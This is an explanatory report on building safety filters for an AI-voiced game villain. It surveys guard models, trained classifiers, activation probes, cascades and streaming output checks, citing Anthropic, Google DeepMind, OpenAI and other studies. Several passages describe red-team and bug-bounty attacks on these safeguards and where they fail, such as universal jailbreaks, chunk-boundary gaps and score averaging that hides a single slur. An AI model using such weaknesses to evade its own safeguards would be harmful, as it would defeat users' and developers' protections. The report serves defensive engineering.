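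For Hask, the studio would generate thousands of lines for each row of the table. It should choose the starting model carefully, because Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. They suggest that assistant training gives a model its own idea of harm, for example that all talk of explosives is dangerous, which conflicts with the finer distinctions in the constitution. A model trained to treat all threats as harmful would therefore be poorly suited to judging Hask.

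The remaining option is to give the policy to a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard every time it judges a reply. The studio needs no training data, and can ask the model to name the rule it applied and give a short reason, which helps when a rule is badly written. This method tends to be slower. The model in *PolicyGuard* typically took 0.67 seconds per decision, but one decision in twenty took more than about 2.4 seconds. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

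A model that has a policy in its prompt may still misapply it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and three policies for each. The first policy contained rules that the model could judge separately. The second added exceptions and conditions, so that one rule could cancel or tighten another. The third kept this structure but used invented terms. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0 percent of cases under the first policy, 35.3 percent under the second and 12.9 percent under the third.

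These figures look worse than they are, because the policies average about twenty rules and a single mistake counts as failure. If a model judged each of twenty rules correctly 97 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all twenty right in about 54 percent of cases (0.97²⁰). A live filter can also be right to block content even if it names the wrong rule. The drop from the first policy to the second is more worrying for Hask, whose policy depends on exceptions. The drop on the third suggests that rules should use ordinary words, even in a game full of invented ones.

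Newer models have the same difficulty. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) examines guards that check AI agents' use of tools. Guards given the policy in a prompt, including one based on GPT-6-luna, let through 10 to 17 percent of forbidden actions. A guard specially trained on such policies let through about 8 percent.

Splitting the policy may help, because OpenAI found that adding policies to a prompt causes small but meaningful losses of accuracy. The studio could run the self-harm rule as a separate check, which would take more computing, and leave slurs to the word list.

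### Why the filter needs to know what is allowed

Listing harmless topics as well as forbidden content can make a filter better at stopping attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples generated from a list of harmless topics. Both versions also learned from a fixed collection of ordinary, harmless conversations, but including the examples from the list improved robustness to attacks by over 40 percent.

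Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful text. Sharma and colleagues think this is because of how they set the threshold, which had to keep false alarms on harmless queries below a limit. Suppose Hask's studio tolerates false alarms on 1 percent of acceptable lines. A classifier trained on threats only as violations might give "I'll burn your mill" a score of 0.9. The studio would have to raise the threshold to 0.95 to allow such lines, and a real violation that scored 0.92 would reach the player. If the training data also included thousands of permitted threats, those lines might score 0.2, and the studio could lower the threshold to 0.6 and catch the violation without blocking more of Hask's acceptable lines.

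The permitted list in the chemical-weapons study had three groups: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, such as phishing, which this classifier was supposed to ignore. Leaving out any of the groups reduced performance, especially for the classifier that checked replies. Some permitted entries use wording similar to that of the forbidden list. For example, "Developing release systems for a computer program" resembles a line about release systems for weapons, so the classifier can't treat the phrase "release systems" alone as a sign of danger.

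Other developers build the same contrast into pairs. Alibaba's Qwen team, in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), matched "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that its guard model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, use closer pairs for a commercial guard model at the security company Sangfor. When they add gambling as a forbidden subject, all the new harmless examples are also about gambling, such as advice against it. If the harmless examples were unrelated, the model could learn to separate them from the harmful ones by topic alone, and would then block the advice as well.

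Harmless examples can also be too similar to forbidden ones. Sharma and colleagues dropped one batch of supposedly harmless questions because they resembled the forbidden topics so closely that they made the training data noisy. Ming and colleagues check each label against a description of the particular threat, which may be why close pairs work for them. The studio should at least have a writer read a sample of Hask's generated pairs, because a mislabelled threat teaches the classifier the wrong boundary.

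### Safe, controversial and unsafe

A studio that doesn't want to train a classifier can use one that comes with its own policy, such as Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard labels text "Unsafe" if it is harmful in most situations, "Safe" if it is harmless in most, and "Controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application's standards. A developer can be strict and treat Controversial text as Unsafe, or be loose and treat it as Safe.

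People had labelled few examples as controversial, so the Qwen team used differences between models' labels to find more. It split the training data in half and trained models on one half, varying the proportion of safe to unsafe examples so that some models were strict and others lenient. These models then labelled the other half. Where their labels differed, the team marked the example as Controversial. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The middle label therefore covers text whose classification changes with a modest change in strictness.

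Which reading is better depends on whose policy the test uses. The table gives F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard that can check text as a model generates it.

| Benchmark | Text judged | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | User messages | 75.3 | 80.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | User messages | 74.0 | 80.3 |
| Aegis | User messages | 85.7 | 75.5 |
| BeaverTails | Replies | 85.9 | 85.5 |
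| XSTest | Replies | 87.5 | 88.9 |

The people who labelled ToxicChat, a collection of queries to an open-source chatbot, were much more permissive than those who labelled Aegis. Kavumba and colleagues also attribute the loose reading's advantage on ToxicChat to a likely mismatch of policies.

This can happen without any change in the guard model. Suppose it labels 70 messages Unsafe and 30 Controversial. The loose reading flags only the 70, and the strict reading flags all 100. If the benchmark counts only the 70 as violations, the loose reading is perfect, while the strict reading has a precision of 70 percent and an F1 of 0.82. If the benchmark counts all 100, the strict reading is perfect, and the loose reading has a recall of 70 percent and the same F1.

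The readings differ much less on replies. The Qwen team suspects that benchmarks disagree mainly about risky questions, because some allow a borderline question on the assumption that the model will answer it well, while others block it. The choice of reading may therefore matter less for a filter on Hask's speech than the ToxicChat and Aegis scores suggest.

Published averages can also overstate how well the three-level system performs. The Qwen team reports an average of 88.3 for this version across seven sets of user messages, using whichever reading, strict or loose, scored higher on each set. The average is 86.7 with the strict reading throughout and 85.5 with the loose one. A studio has to choose a reading before it sees the players' messages, so it should compare the two on lines its own writers have labelled.

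Neither reading quite fits Hask. Qwen3Guard's default policy counts depictions of violence as harmful, and its "Unethical Acts" category includes insults and threats, so much of what the studio wants from a villain could violate the policy. The loose reading might let more of it through, but would also allow controversial replies about self-harm. Because the model reports a category as well as a level, the studio could apply the strict reading to self-harm and the loose one to violence. If it switched off "Unethical Acts" to permit insults, it would also stop filtering hate speech, which is in the same category, so it would need another check for slurs.

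### Changing the rules after release

Suppose that, a month after release, players start using "valley rat" as code for a real ethnic group, and Hask repeats it. The slur definition in Hask's policy covers real groups, but the filter has no example showing that this phrase now refers to one. How soon the studio can correct this depends on the detector.

| Detector | What the studio changes | Time the change takes |
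|---|---|---|
| Word list | One entry | Minutes |
| Policy in a prompt | A definition or an example | Minutes |
| Trained classifier | The training examples, then the model | 16–24 hours with Sangfor's automated system, 40–90 hours with its earlier manual process |

The figures for the classifier come from Ming and colleagues, whose system generates about 4,000 examples for each new threat and needs about two hours of human work. A studio without such a system should expect a figure closer to the manual one. It could add the phrase to the word list immediately and retrain the classifier later.

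Because a rule can be edited in minutes, a bad edit can quickly do damage. If the studio adds "names for groups of people" to the definition of a slur, the filter may stop Hask from calling anyone a peasant. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* includes test cases with each policy, and developers should run them before releasing an edited version.

*Persona Guardrail* describes a fuller procedure. Editors work on a draft while the live filter uses a fixed copy of the policy. The draft must pass three sets of tests: clear cases that it must not start getting wrong, difficult cases and attacks, and a sample of real conversations. If it fails, the old policy stays in force; otherwise, the draft first runs in shadow mode, judging a sample of live conversations without affecting what users see. For Hask, the studio could include "You fight like a goat in a sack" in the clear cases and use shadow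 mode to see how many other harmless insults the new definition would have blocked.

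## Choosing where to check and which detector to use

A policy for Baron Hask defines which replies to stop. The studio also has to decide which part of the conversation to check and what kind of detector to use. These choices depend on each other because some detectors work only on certain parts of the conversation.

### Five places to check

Suppose a player tells Hask, "I don't think anyone would miss me," and the model writes a reply. Software can check the player's message, the model's internal calculations, the reply alone, the message and reply together, or the whole session.

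A check on the player's message can run before the model writes a reply. That is enough for Hask's self-harm rule, which blocks any reply to a message about self-harm, but the other rules depend on what Hask says. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI trained the model to focus on the safety of its answer rather than the user's apparent intent, because a question about biology or cybersecurity may be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail.

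Input checks do stop many deliberate attempts to get harmful answers. Sharma and colleagues sampled prompts from people trying to extract information about weapons. A model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14 percent of them. An input classifier cut this to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5 percent. These people wanted particular answers, so their prompts usually contained some evidence of what they were after. But Hask might insult a player's school after a remark about the weather, and an input check wouldn't prevent this because the remark is harmless.

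The second place is inside the model. At every token, a language model calculates long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far and what is likely to follow. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that a probe can in principle flag offending words before the model produces them, which a text classifier cannot do. But the developer needs access to the activations, which a studio has if it runs a downloadable model on its own servers. A studio that rents a model over the internet usually gets only text. A probe also works only with the model it was built for, so changing the model behind Hask means training a new probe.

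Checking only the reply catches slurs and dangerous instructions whatever the player said beforehand, but it can't distinguish the two uses of "Nobody will mourn you" in Hask's policy. Anthropic's testers found the same problem with weapons information, where judging replies in isolation missed content whose meaning depended on the input.

An exchange classifier judges the reply together with the input that led to it, which can settle such cases. It has more text to process, and it still cannot use anything outside that text. Hask's policy supplies the player's last three messages, so if the player mentioned a real bereavement before those, the classifier will not connect it with a joke about graves.

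Some problems only show up over a whole session. One insult from Hask is part of the game, but forty in a row aimed at a player who keeps asking for them to stop may not be. OpenAI came to a similar view of long-running AI agents after incidents with a new model, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. A session check tends to act late, because by the time a pattern is clear, the player has already heard most of it. Longer context can also make detection harder. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at the AI company Reflection AI in which every type of cyber-misuse detector tried became less accurate at judging a passage as the amount of text before it grew. Differences in content may explain part of the decline.

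### Five kinds of detector

The studio can use a word filter, a small trained classifier (typically up to a few billion parameters) or a large guard model that reads the policy. It can also use a probe or a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its verdict.

| Detector | Typical time for a verdict | Running cost | Best suited to | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | Under a millisecond | Almost none | Fixed words, such as slurs | Text |
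| Small classifier | Tens of milliseconds | Low | Stable rules with many examples | Text |
| Large guard model | Tenths of a second | High | Fine distinctions, changing rules | Text |
| Reasoning model | A second or more | Highest | Exceptions and unusual cases | Text |
| Probe | Little beyond the model's own time | Very low | Subjects covered by its training | Activations |

The times are rough and depend on hardware. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe guard models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their figures imply that a verdict takes at most about 40 milliseconds on an Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip. They estimate a millisecond or less on a chip they designed, which nobody has manufactured yet.

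Reasoning takes longer because the model has to generate it token by token. On the same B300, a general model with 1.7 billion parameters took 2.15 milliseconds per token for one user and 6.35 milliseconds when sixteen users shared the chip. If a guard of that size wrote 500 tokens of reasoning, Hask's player would wait about 1.1 seconds on an otherwise idle chip and 3.2 seconds on the shared one. Larger models would usually be slower.

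A small trained detector can outperform a larger prompted one. Sharma and colleagues compared trained classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku with three prompted versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, caused fewer extra refusals and used less computing power. When the researchers trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, however, the larger ones were more robust.

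Probes need little extra compute because the generating model has already done most of the computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the model they monitored. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector did better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, studied "prompted probing", which uses some extra compute during the check to improve on a plain probe.

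More recent probes can compete with much larger models. Alfano and colleagues trained one with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million labelled passages. They set every detector's threshold to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a validation set. On the test set, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large model judging the text against a written policy, caught 72.7 percent.

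That comparison somewhat overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged 10.8 percent of harmless passages, against 7.2 percent for Kimi K3. On the easier question of whether a session contained any harm, the probe and Kimi K3 were nearly level, at 94.1 and 92.6 percent. The probe's main advantage was in locating the harm, which is useful for a guardrail that has to stop one particular reply. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56 percent and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03 percent, although Kimi K3 judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token. The large models were also better at judging isolated requests when few false alarms were allowed.

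Even a tiny probe can slow a busy server. With 64 users, running it on the same chips as the model reduced output by 4.8 percent and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip cut the loss to 0.6 percent. A studio with a dozen rules might need a dozen probes. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that the overhead of multiple probes adds up and that their decisions are hard to explain. Its simplified probes combine a few readable features and use 99.98 percent less memory than a full-sized probe. They averaged 80.5 percent accuracy, against 81.7 percent for the full-sized version.

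### Anthropic's first generation

Anthropic has published overhead figures and test results for two generations of a guardrail meant to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first used separate classifiers for the user's prompt and the model's reply, both trained on examples generated from a written constitution. The output classifier rescored the reply at each token, and the software stopped the reply if the score crossed a threshold.

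Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Participants had to get answers to ten weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it as it was.

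The better-known figures come from a later version with smaller classifiers and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. The researchers generated attacks automatically by combining known techniques, instead of recruiting people. They removed prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, and kept some techniques out of the classifiers' training data to test them on unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of these synthetic attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent.

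Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. The classifiers also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The attack figure may be a little optimistic, because the researchers used their jailbreak data to choose the thresholds, and an automated test cannot invent new techniques when an attack fails, as a determined person can. Anthropic reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

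### Judging the exchange, and paying for it

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the first generation's separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then repeatedly checks the reply in its full context as the reply grows. The team's existing input classifiers could do this without special training. Compute use rose by 50 percent because a model the size of Claude Haiku now processed replies that a smaller model had handled before.

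The team then made the system cheaper with a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share q of the traffic, the average cost is

C = c₁ + q × c₂

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10 percent of exchanges. Taking the cost of the second stage as 1 gives

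C = 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade therefore uses 43 percent of the compute needed to run the second stage on every exchange. The first stage uses less compute per exchange than the second, but it accounts for 77 percent of the total (0.333 of 0.433) because it runs on every exchange.

| Cost of first stage | Share passed on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 0.43 |
| 1/3 | 5% | 0.38 |
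| 1/6 | 10% | 0.27 |
| Close to 0 | 5.5% | 0.06 |
| 1/3 | 60% | 0.93 |

Halving the share passed to the second stage saves much less computing than halving what the first stage uses. Anthropic's new system used 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, a larger saving than the formula gives. A newer model and more efficient software cut the second-stage classifier's own computing to about a third, and the cascade accounts for the rest of the saving.

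In a cascade, the second stage never receives what the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 95 percent of violations and the second catches 90 percent of those, the system's recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent. But the second stage can clear most of the first stage's false alarms. If the first stage passes on 10 percent of acceptable exchanges and the second wrongly blocks 1 percent of those, users lose only 0.1 percent of acceptable exchanges. A developer can therefore make the first stage very sensitive. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their first stage's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

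### Adding a probe

Since most of the remaining cost was in the first stage, the team replaced the small classifier with a probe. For each token t, the probe multiplies the model's activations by weights it has learned, adds a constant, and turns the result into a probability:

z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t))

Here a_t is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. One odd token can produce a very high score, so in training the researchers averaged the raw scores of 16 consecutive tokens:

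z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8. By itself, the score of 8 corresponds to a probability above 99.9 percent, but the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to 20 percent, so a single spike does not raise the alarm. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 produce a probability of 73 percent. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

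Training was also difficult because the labels described whole exchanges, but the probe had to judge each token as it arrived. Two exchanges might share the same harmless opening, with only one later becoming dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent probability of harm for the opening, since it appears once with each label. The researchers instead gave the most weight to tokens to which the probe assigned the highest probability of harm. The shared opening then has little effect on training, while the probe is penalised heavily for assigning a high probability of harm in a harmless exchange.

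A probe needs very little computation by the standards of language models. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe reading every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In the finished system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The software then combines the two raw scores:

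z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is −0.15, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the probe did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier. Combined, they did better than either one alone or two text classifiers together. The probe alone wrongly flagged more harmless scientific questions.

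### What the tests established

The researchers tested each system by paying people to attack it. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals in production |
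|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the best-supported result. The probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of traffic, so the compute formula gives about 0.055, an eighth of the 0.43 for the two-stage cascade. The measured values, 3.5 and 27.8, have the same ratio. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1 percent when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

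The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would yield an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate, which is better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps. The comparison is imperfect because the guarded models differed and the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way.

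The refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025, during which the system judged exchanges without affecting users. It is much lower than the first generation's 0.38 percentage points, but most of the drop has little to do with the probe or the cascade. When the team rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent, and the cascade without a probe refused even less than the final system. The 0.38 figure also counted conversations, while the 0.05 figure counts queries.

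No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but one high-risk vulnerability remained. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The team also warns that software faults can defeat a good classifier. In the first-generation trial, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered.

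### Google DeepMind's version

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They studied only the user's input. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

Their cascade sets two thresholds on the probe's score. A prompt below the lower threshold passes, one above the higher threshold counts as an attack, and one in between goes to a language model with written instructions. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the language model would judge a prompt that scored 0.6. Anthropic's probe can also clear an exchange by itself, but it cannot block one until the second classifier has scored it.

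A probe that averaged its scores over the entire prompt missed 99 percent of attacks inside very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones. Taking the highest point of a moving average reduced the misses to 1.7 percent but wrongly flagged 13.6 percent of harmless long prompts. The team selected a probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, with learned weights for each token. It missed 3.0 percent of attacks in long prompts and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of harmless long prompts.

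| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on short security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses on short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses on attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses on conversations that become harmful over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses on known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
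| Misses on attacks from automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither detector is always better, so combining them can beat both. The team's overall error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By that measure, the best results came from using the probe for most prompts and sending about 8 percent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade of this kind could have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the saving is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

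### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's two-tier monitor for GPT-5 first sorts content by topic. The GPT-5 system card, as quoted by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes the first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology. Only content on a high-risk subject goes on to the second tier, which takes more compute. A student's question about cell division would therefore go to the second tier, while Anthropic's probe would ideally let it through as harmless.

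A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose, so a topic filter can be simple and still miss little. The filter works well as long as the topic makes up a small share of traffic. Published results for the monitor are less detailed than Anthropic's. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside review of a related product, cites OpenAI's reported score of 84 percent for the monitor on one test set and questions whether the safeguards would hold up against persistent users.

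OpenAI has since adopted probes as well, at least for monitoring AI agents inside the company. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer, with a model-based reviewer and an investigating agent above them.

### From weapons to insults

All three companies designed these systems for narrow subjects where a failure could be catastrophic. A game or companion app mostly has to handle profanity, hate and sexual content, which are more common and often harder to define. The designs will probably transfer to these apps better than the reported figures will. Kramár and colleagues expect many of their findings to carry over to other kinds of misuse, while Alfano and colleagues say each new category will need its own training data, policy and tests.

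The compute savings depend on suspicious content being rare. Few people ask a general assistant about nerve agents, so Anthropic's probe can clear more than 94 percent of traffic. Hask, however, threatens or insults someone in most replies. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on 60 percent of replies, the cascade uses 93 percent of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. If it passes on more than two-thirds, the cascade uses more compute than the second stage alone. A topic filter for violence would be useless in Hask's scenes, but one for self-harm or real poisons could work well.

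False alarms will also be more common. Anthropic's 0.05 percent comes from traffic that is mostly unrelated to the forbidden subject. In Google's tests, the selected probe wrongly flagged short, attack-like security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the ratio was almost fifty to one. Most of Hask's acceptable lines resemble violations, so the studio should expect false-alarm rates closer to those for the security questions.

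What counts as a missed violation also differs. Anthropic's tests counted an answer as harmful only if it contained at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and an attack as high-risk only if it worked on most of the questions. A slur can do harm with a single word. The 16-token average that protects a weapons probe from false alarms could hide that word, just as it hid the lone score of 8 in the example above. A word list or a detector without averaging is a better choice for slurs.

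In a companion app, the same sexual reply may be acceptable for an adult who has chosen it and forbidden for a 14-year-old. The text of a conversation rarely establishes the user's age, so the app has to supply it or apply the stricter rule to everyone. Some users will try hard to get forbidden scenes, so Anthropic's practice of paying people to attack the system is worth copying even where the content is less dangerous.

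For Hask, these considerations might lead to the following arrangement.

| Rule | Where to check | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs | Reply | Word list, with a small classifier for disguised spellings |
| Self-harm | Player's last three messages | Sensitive small classifier, then a large guard model |
| Dangerous instructions | Reply with its input | Topic filter, then a large guard model |
| Insults aimed at the real player | Reply with its input | Small classifier trained on Hask's own lines |
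| Persistent cruelty | Whole session | Reasoning model |

Only the first four checks have to finish before the player hears a reply. The reasoning model can review the session while the next scene loads, when a three-second delay does no harm. It can then signal the game to make Hask gentler or end the conversation. If the studio runs the model on its own servers, it could later replace some of the small classifiers with probes, using the labelled lines it has collected by then.

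## Checking output while it is being generated

A guard model has the most context when Hask's reply is complete, because a sentence that opens like a threat to the player may turn out to be about the player's horse. But waiting for the full reply leaves the player in silence, and playing it immediately creates an exposure window in which the player can hear speech that hasn't been checked.

*Streaming vs Blocking*, OpenAI's guide to its guardrail library, describes a default mode in which the user sees the reply only after the output checks finish. In the optional streaming mode, the checks run while the user reads, so violating content "may briefly appear". As a middle option, a developer can check the reply in pieces.

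### When the checks run

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe a schedule as the list of positions in a reply at which the guard runs. For a reply of T tokens, the main options are:

- End of reply: (T)
- Chunks of c tokens: (c, 2c, 3c, …, T)
- Sentences: (τ₁, τ₂, τ₃, …, T), where τ_i is the position at which sentence i ends
- Tokens: (1, 2, 3, …, T)

The developer must also decide whether the software holds each block of text until the guard has judged it or shows the text immediately. Let b be the number of tokens in a block, v the model's speed in tokens per second, and D the time the guard needs for a verdict. If the software holds the text, the user waits this long for the first words:

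wait = b/v + D

If the software shows the text immediately, the wait disappears and an exposure window opens. For a violation that is complete at position m, with the next check at position γ, the window is

exposure = (γ − m)/v + D

Exposure is longest when the violation comes right at the start of a block. It then lasts almost exactly b/v + D, the same as the wait, so the developer is choosing between making the user wait that long and risking exposure for that long.

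Villains like to make speeches. Suppose Hask delivers one of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, and the model writes 50 tokens a second.

| Check after | Number of checks | Time to fill a block (b/v) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reply | 1 | 8 seconds |
| Each 200-token chunk | 2 | 4 seconds |
| Each 20-token sentence | 20 | 0.4 seconds |
| Each token | 400 | 0.02 seconds |

Holding back 200 tokens makes the player wait four seconds, and holding back a 20-token sentence makes them wait 0.4 seconds, plus the time the guard takes. The last column also shows how fast the guard has to be to keep up with the model. A guard that takes 0.1 seconds finishes checking one sentence before the next is complete, but if it ran on every token, five more tokens would arrive during each check.

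Frequent checks also take more computing. If the guard rereads the reply from the beginning each time, the number of tokens it reads is

b + 2b + 3b + … + Kb = T(K + 1)/2

where K is the number of checks. For Hask's speech that is 4,200 tokens with a check after each sentence and 80,200 with a check after each token, compared with 400 for a single check at the end. A guard that runs on every token therefore has to keep its earlier calculations and add to them.

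### Chunks in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library uses fixed-length chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives the default settings and two alternatives. The times below again assume 50 tokens a second.

| Configuration | Chunk | Carried over from the previous chunk | Order | Time to fill a chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 tokens | 50 tokens | Show, then check | 4 seconds |
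| Low-latency | 50 tokens | 20 tokens | Show, then check | 1 second |
| Safety-first | 300 tokens | 75 tokens | Check, then show | 6 seconds |

If a developer turns on streamed checks and leaves the other settings alone, users can see text before it has been fully checked. If a check fails, the stream ends with an error message, but the user keeps the text that has already arrived. According to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, the developer's application is responsible for handling that text.

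The two NVIDIA pages give conflicting descriptions of the default. In *Stream Smarter and Safer*, the user receives tokens as the model produces them, while a copy collects in the buffer for checking. In the configuration page's diagram, the buffer fills first, and the user then receives the whole chunk just before the check. If the diagram is right, the player would wait four seconds and still receive unchecked text. A studio should measure how long the first word takes to appear before relying on either description.

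Chunk size also affects accuracy. NVIDIA recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and warns that chunks of 128 tokens can miss violations that span two chunks. The software therefore carries some tokens over from each chunk to the next check. With the default settings, the second check covers tokens 151 to 400, so it can include a sentence that crosses the boundary at token 200.

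An overlap of fixed length can't catch everything. Hask might remark, "You said you live by the station," boast about his horses for 300 tokens, and finish with "I'll be waiting there tonight." The text checked with the last chunk would no longer include the mention of the station. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) shows that an overlap of any fixed length can fail to enforce a rule about two phrases if any amount of text may come between them. Frost's filter records which parts of each forbidden pattern have already appeared, so it doesn't need to keep the old text. In about 202,000 test cases, it always made the same decision as a filter that reread everything. However, it recognises only exact patterns, so a paraphrase would get past it.

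Frost also describes a problem with word lists. If one chunk ends in "ass" and the next completes the word "assassin", a filter that treats the end of a chunk as the end of a word will block it, even though Hask has good reason to say it. The simplest precaution is to divide the text only at spaces. The filter must also finish its check before the software releases the chunk that completes a forbidden phrase, because the software cannot recall it afterwards.

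Most of Hask's lines are far shorter than 200 tokens. All three of NVIDIA's configurations would check a 40-token threat only once, at the end, so chunks of this size mainly matter for tutors and assistants that write at length.

### SentGuard's hidden buffer

Yu and colleagues' SentGuard, published in June 2026, checks the reply sentence by sentence and hides most of the guard's working time from the user. It works like this:

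1. The model writes the first sentence into a buffer that the user can't see.
2. While the model writes the second sentence, SentGuard judges the first one together with the user's message.
3. If the first sentence passes, the software shows it. SentGuard then judges the first two sentences together while the model writes the third.
4. If a check fails, the software stops the reply, and the user never sees the sentence that failed.

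The "sentences" are short because the software ends one at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, so "Kneel, or I'll burn your mill" counts as two. In the team's tests, the average "sentence" had about 10 tokens, which takes 0.2 seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second.

For a reply of N tokens in M pieces, the time until the whole reply has passed is

total = N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D

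Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

Δ is the extra time the user waits when the guard takes longer to check a piece than the model takes to write the next one. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and SentGuard took 36 milliseconds per check. At 50 tokens a second, Δ is zero, so the user waits only an extra 36 milliseconds, for the final check. A system that paused the model for every check would add 16 × 36, or 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, SentGuard is slightly slower than the model, and Yu and colleagues calculated an added wait of about a tenth of a second. They calculated these figures by replaying finished replies with an average guard time, so a busy server with some slow checks would add longer delays.

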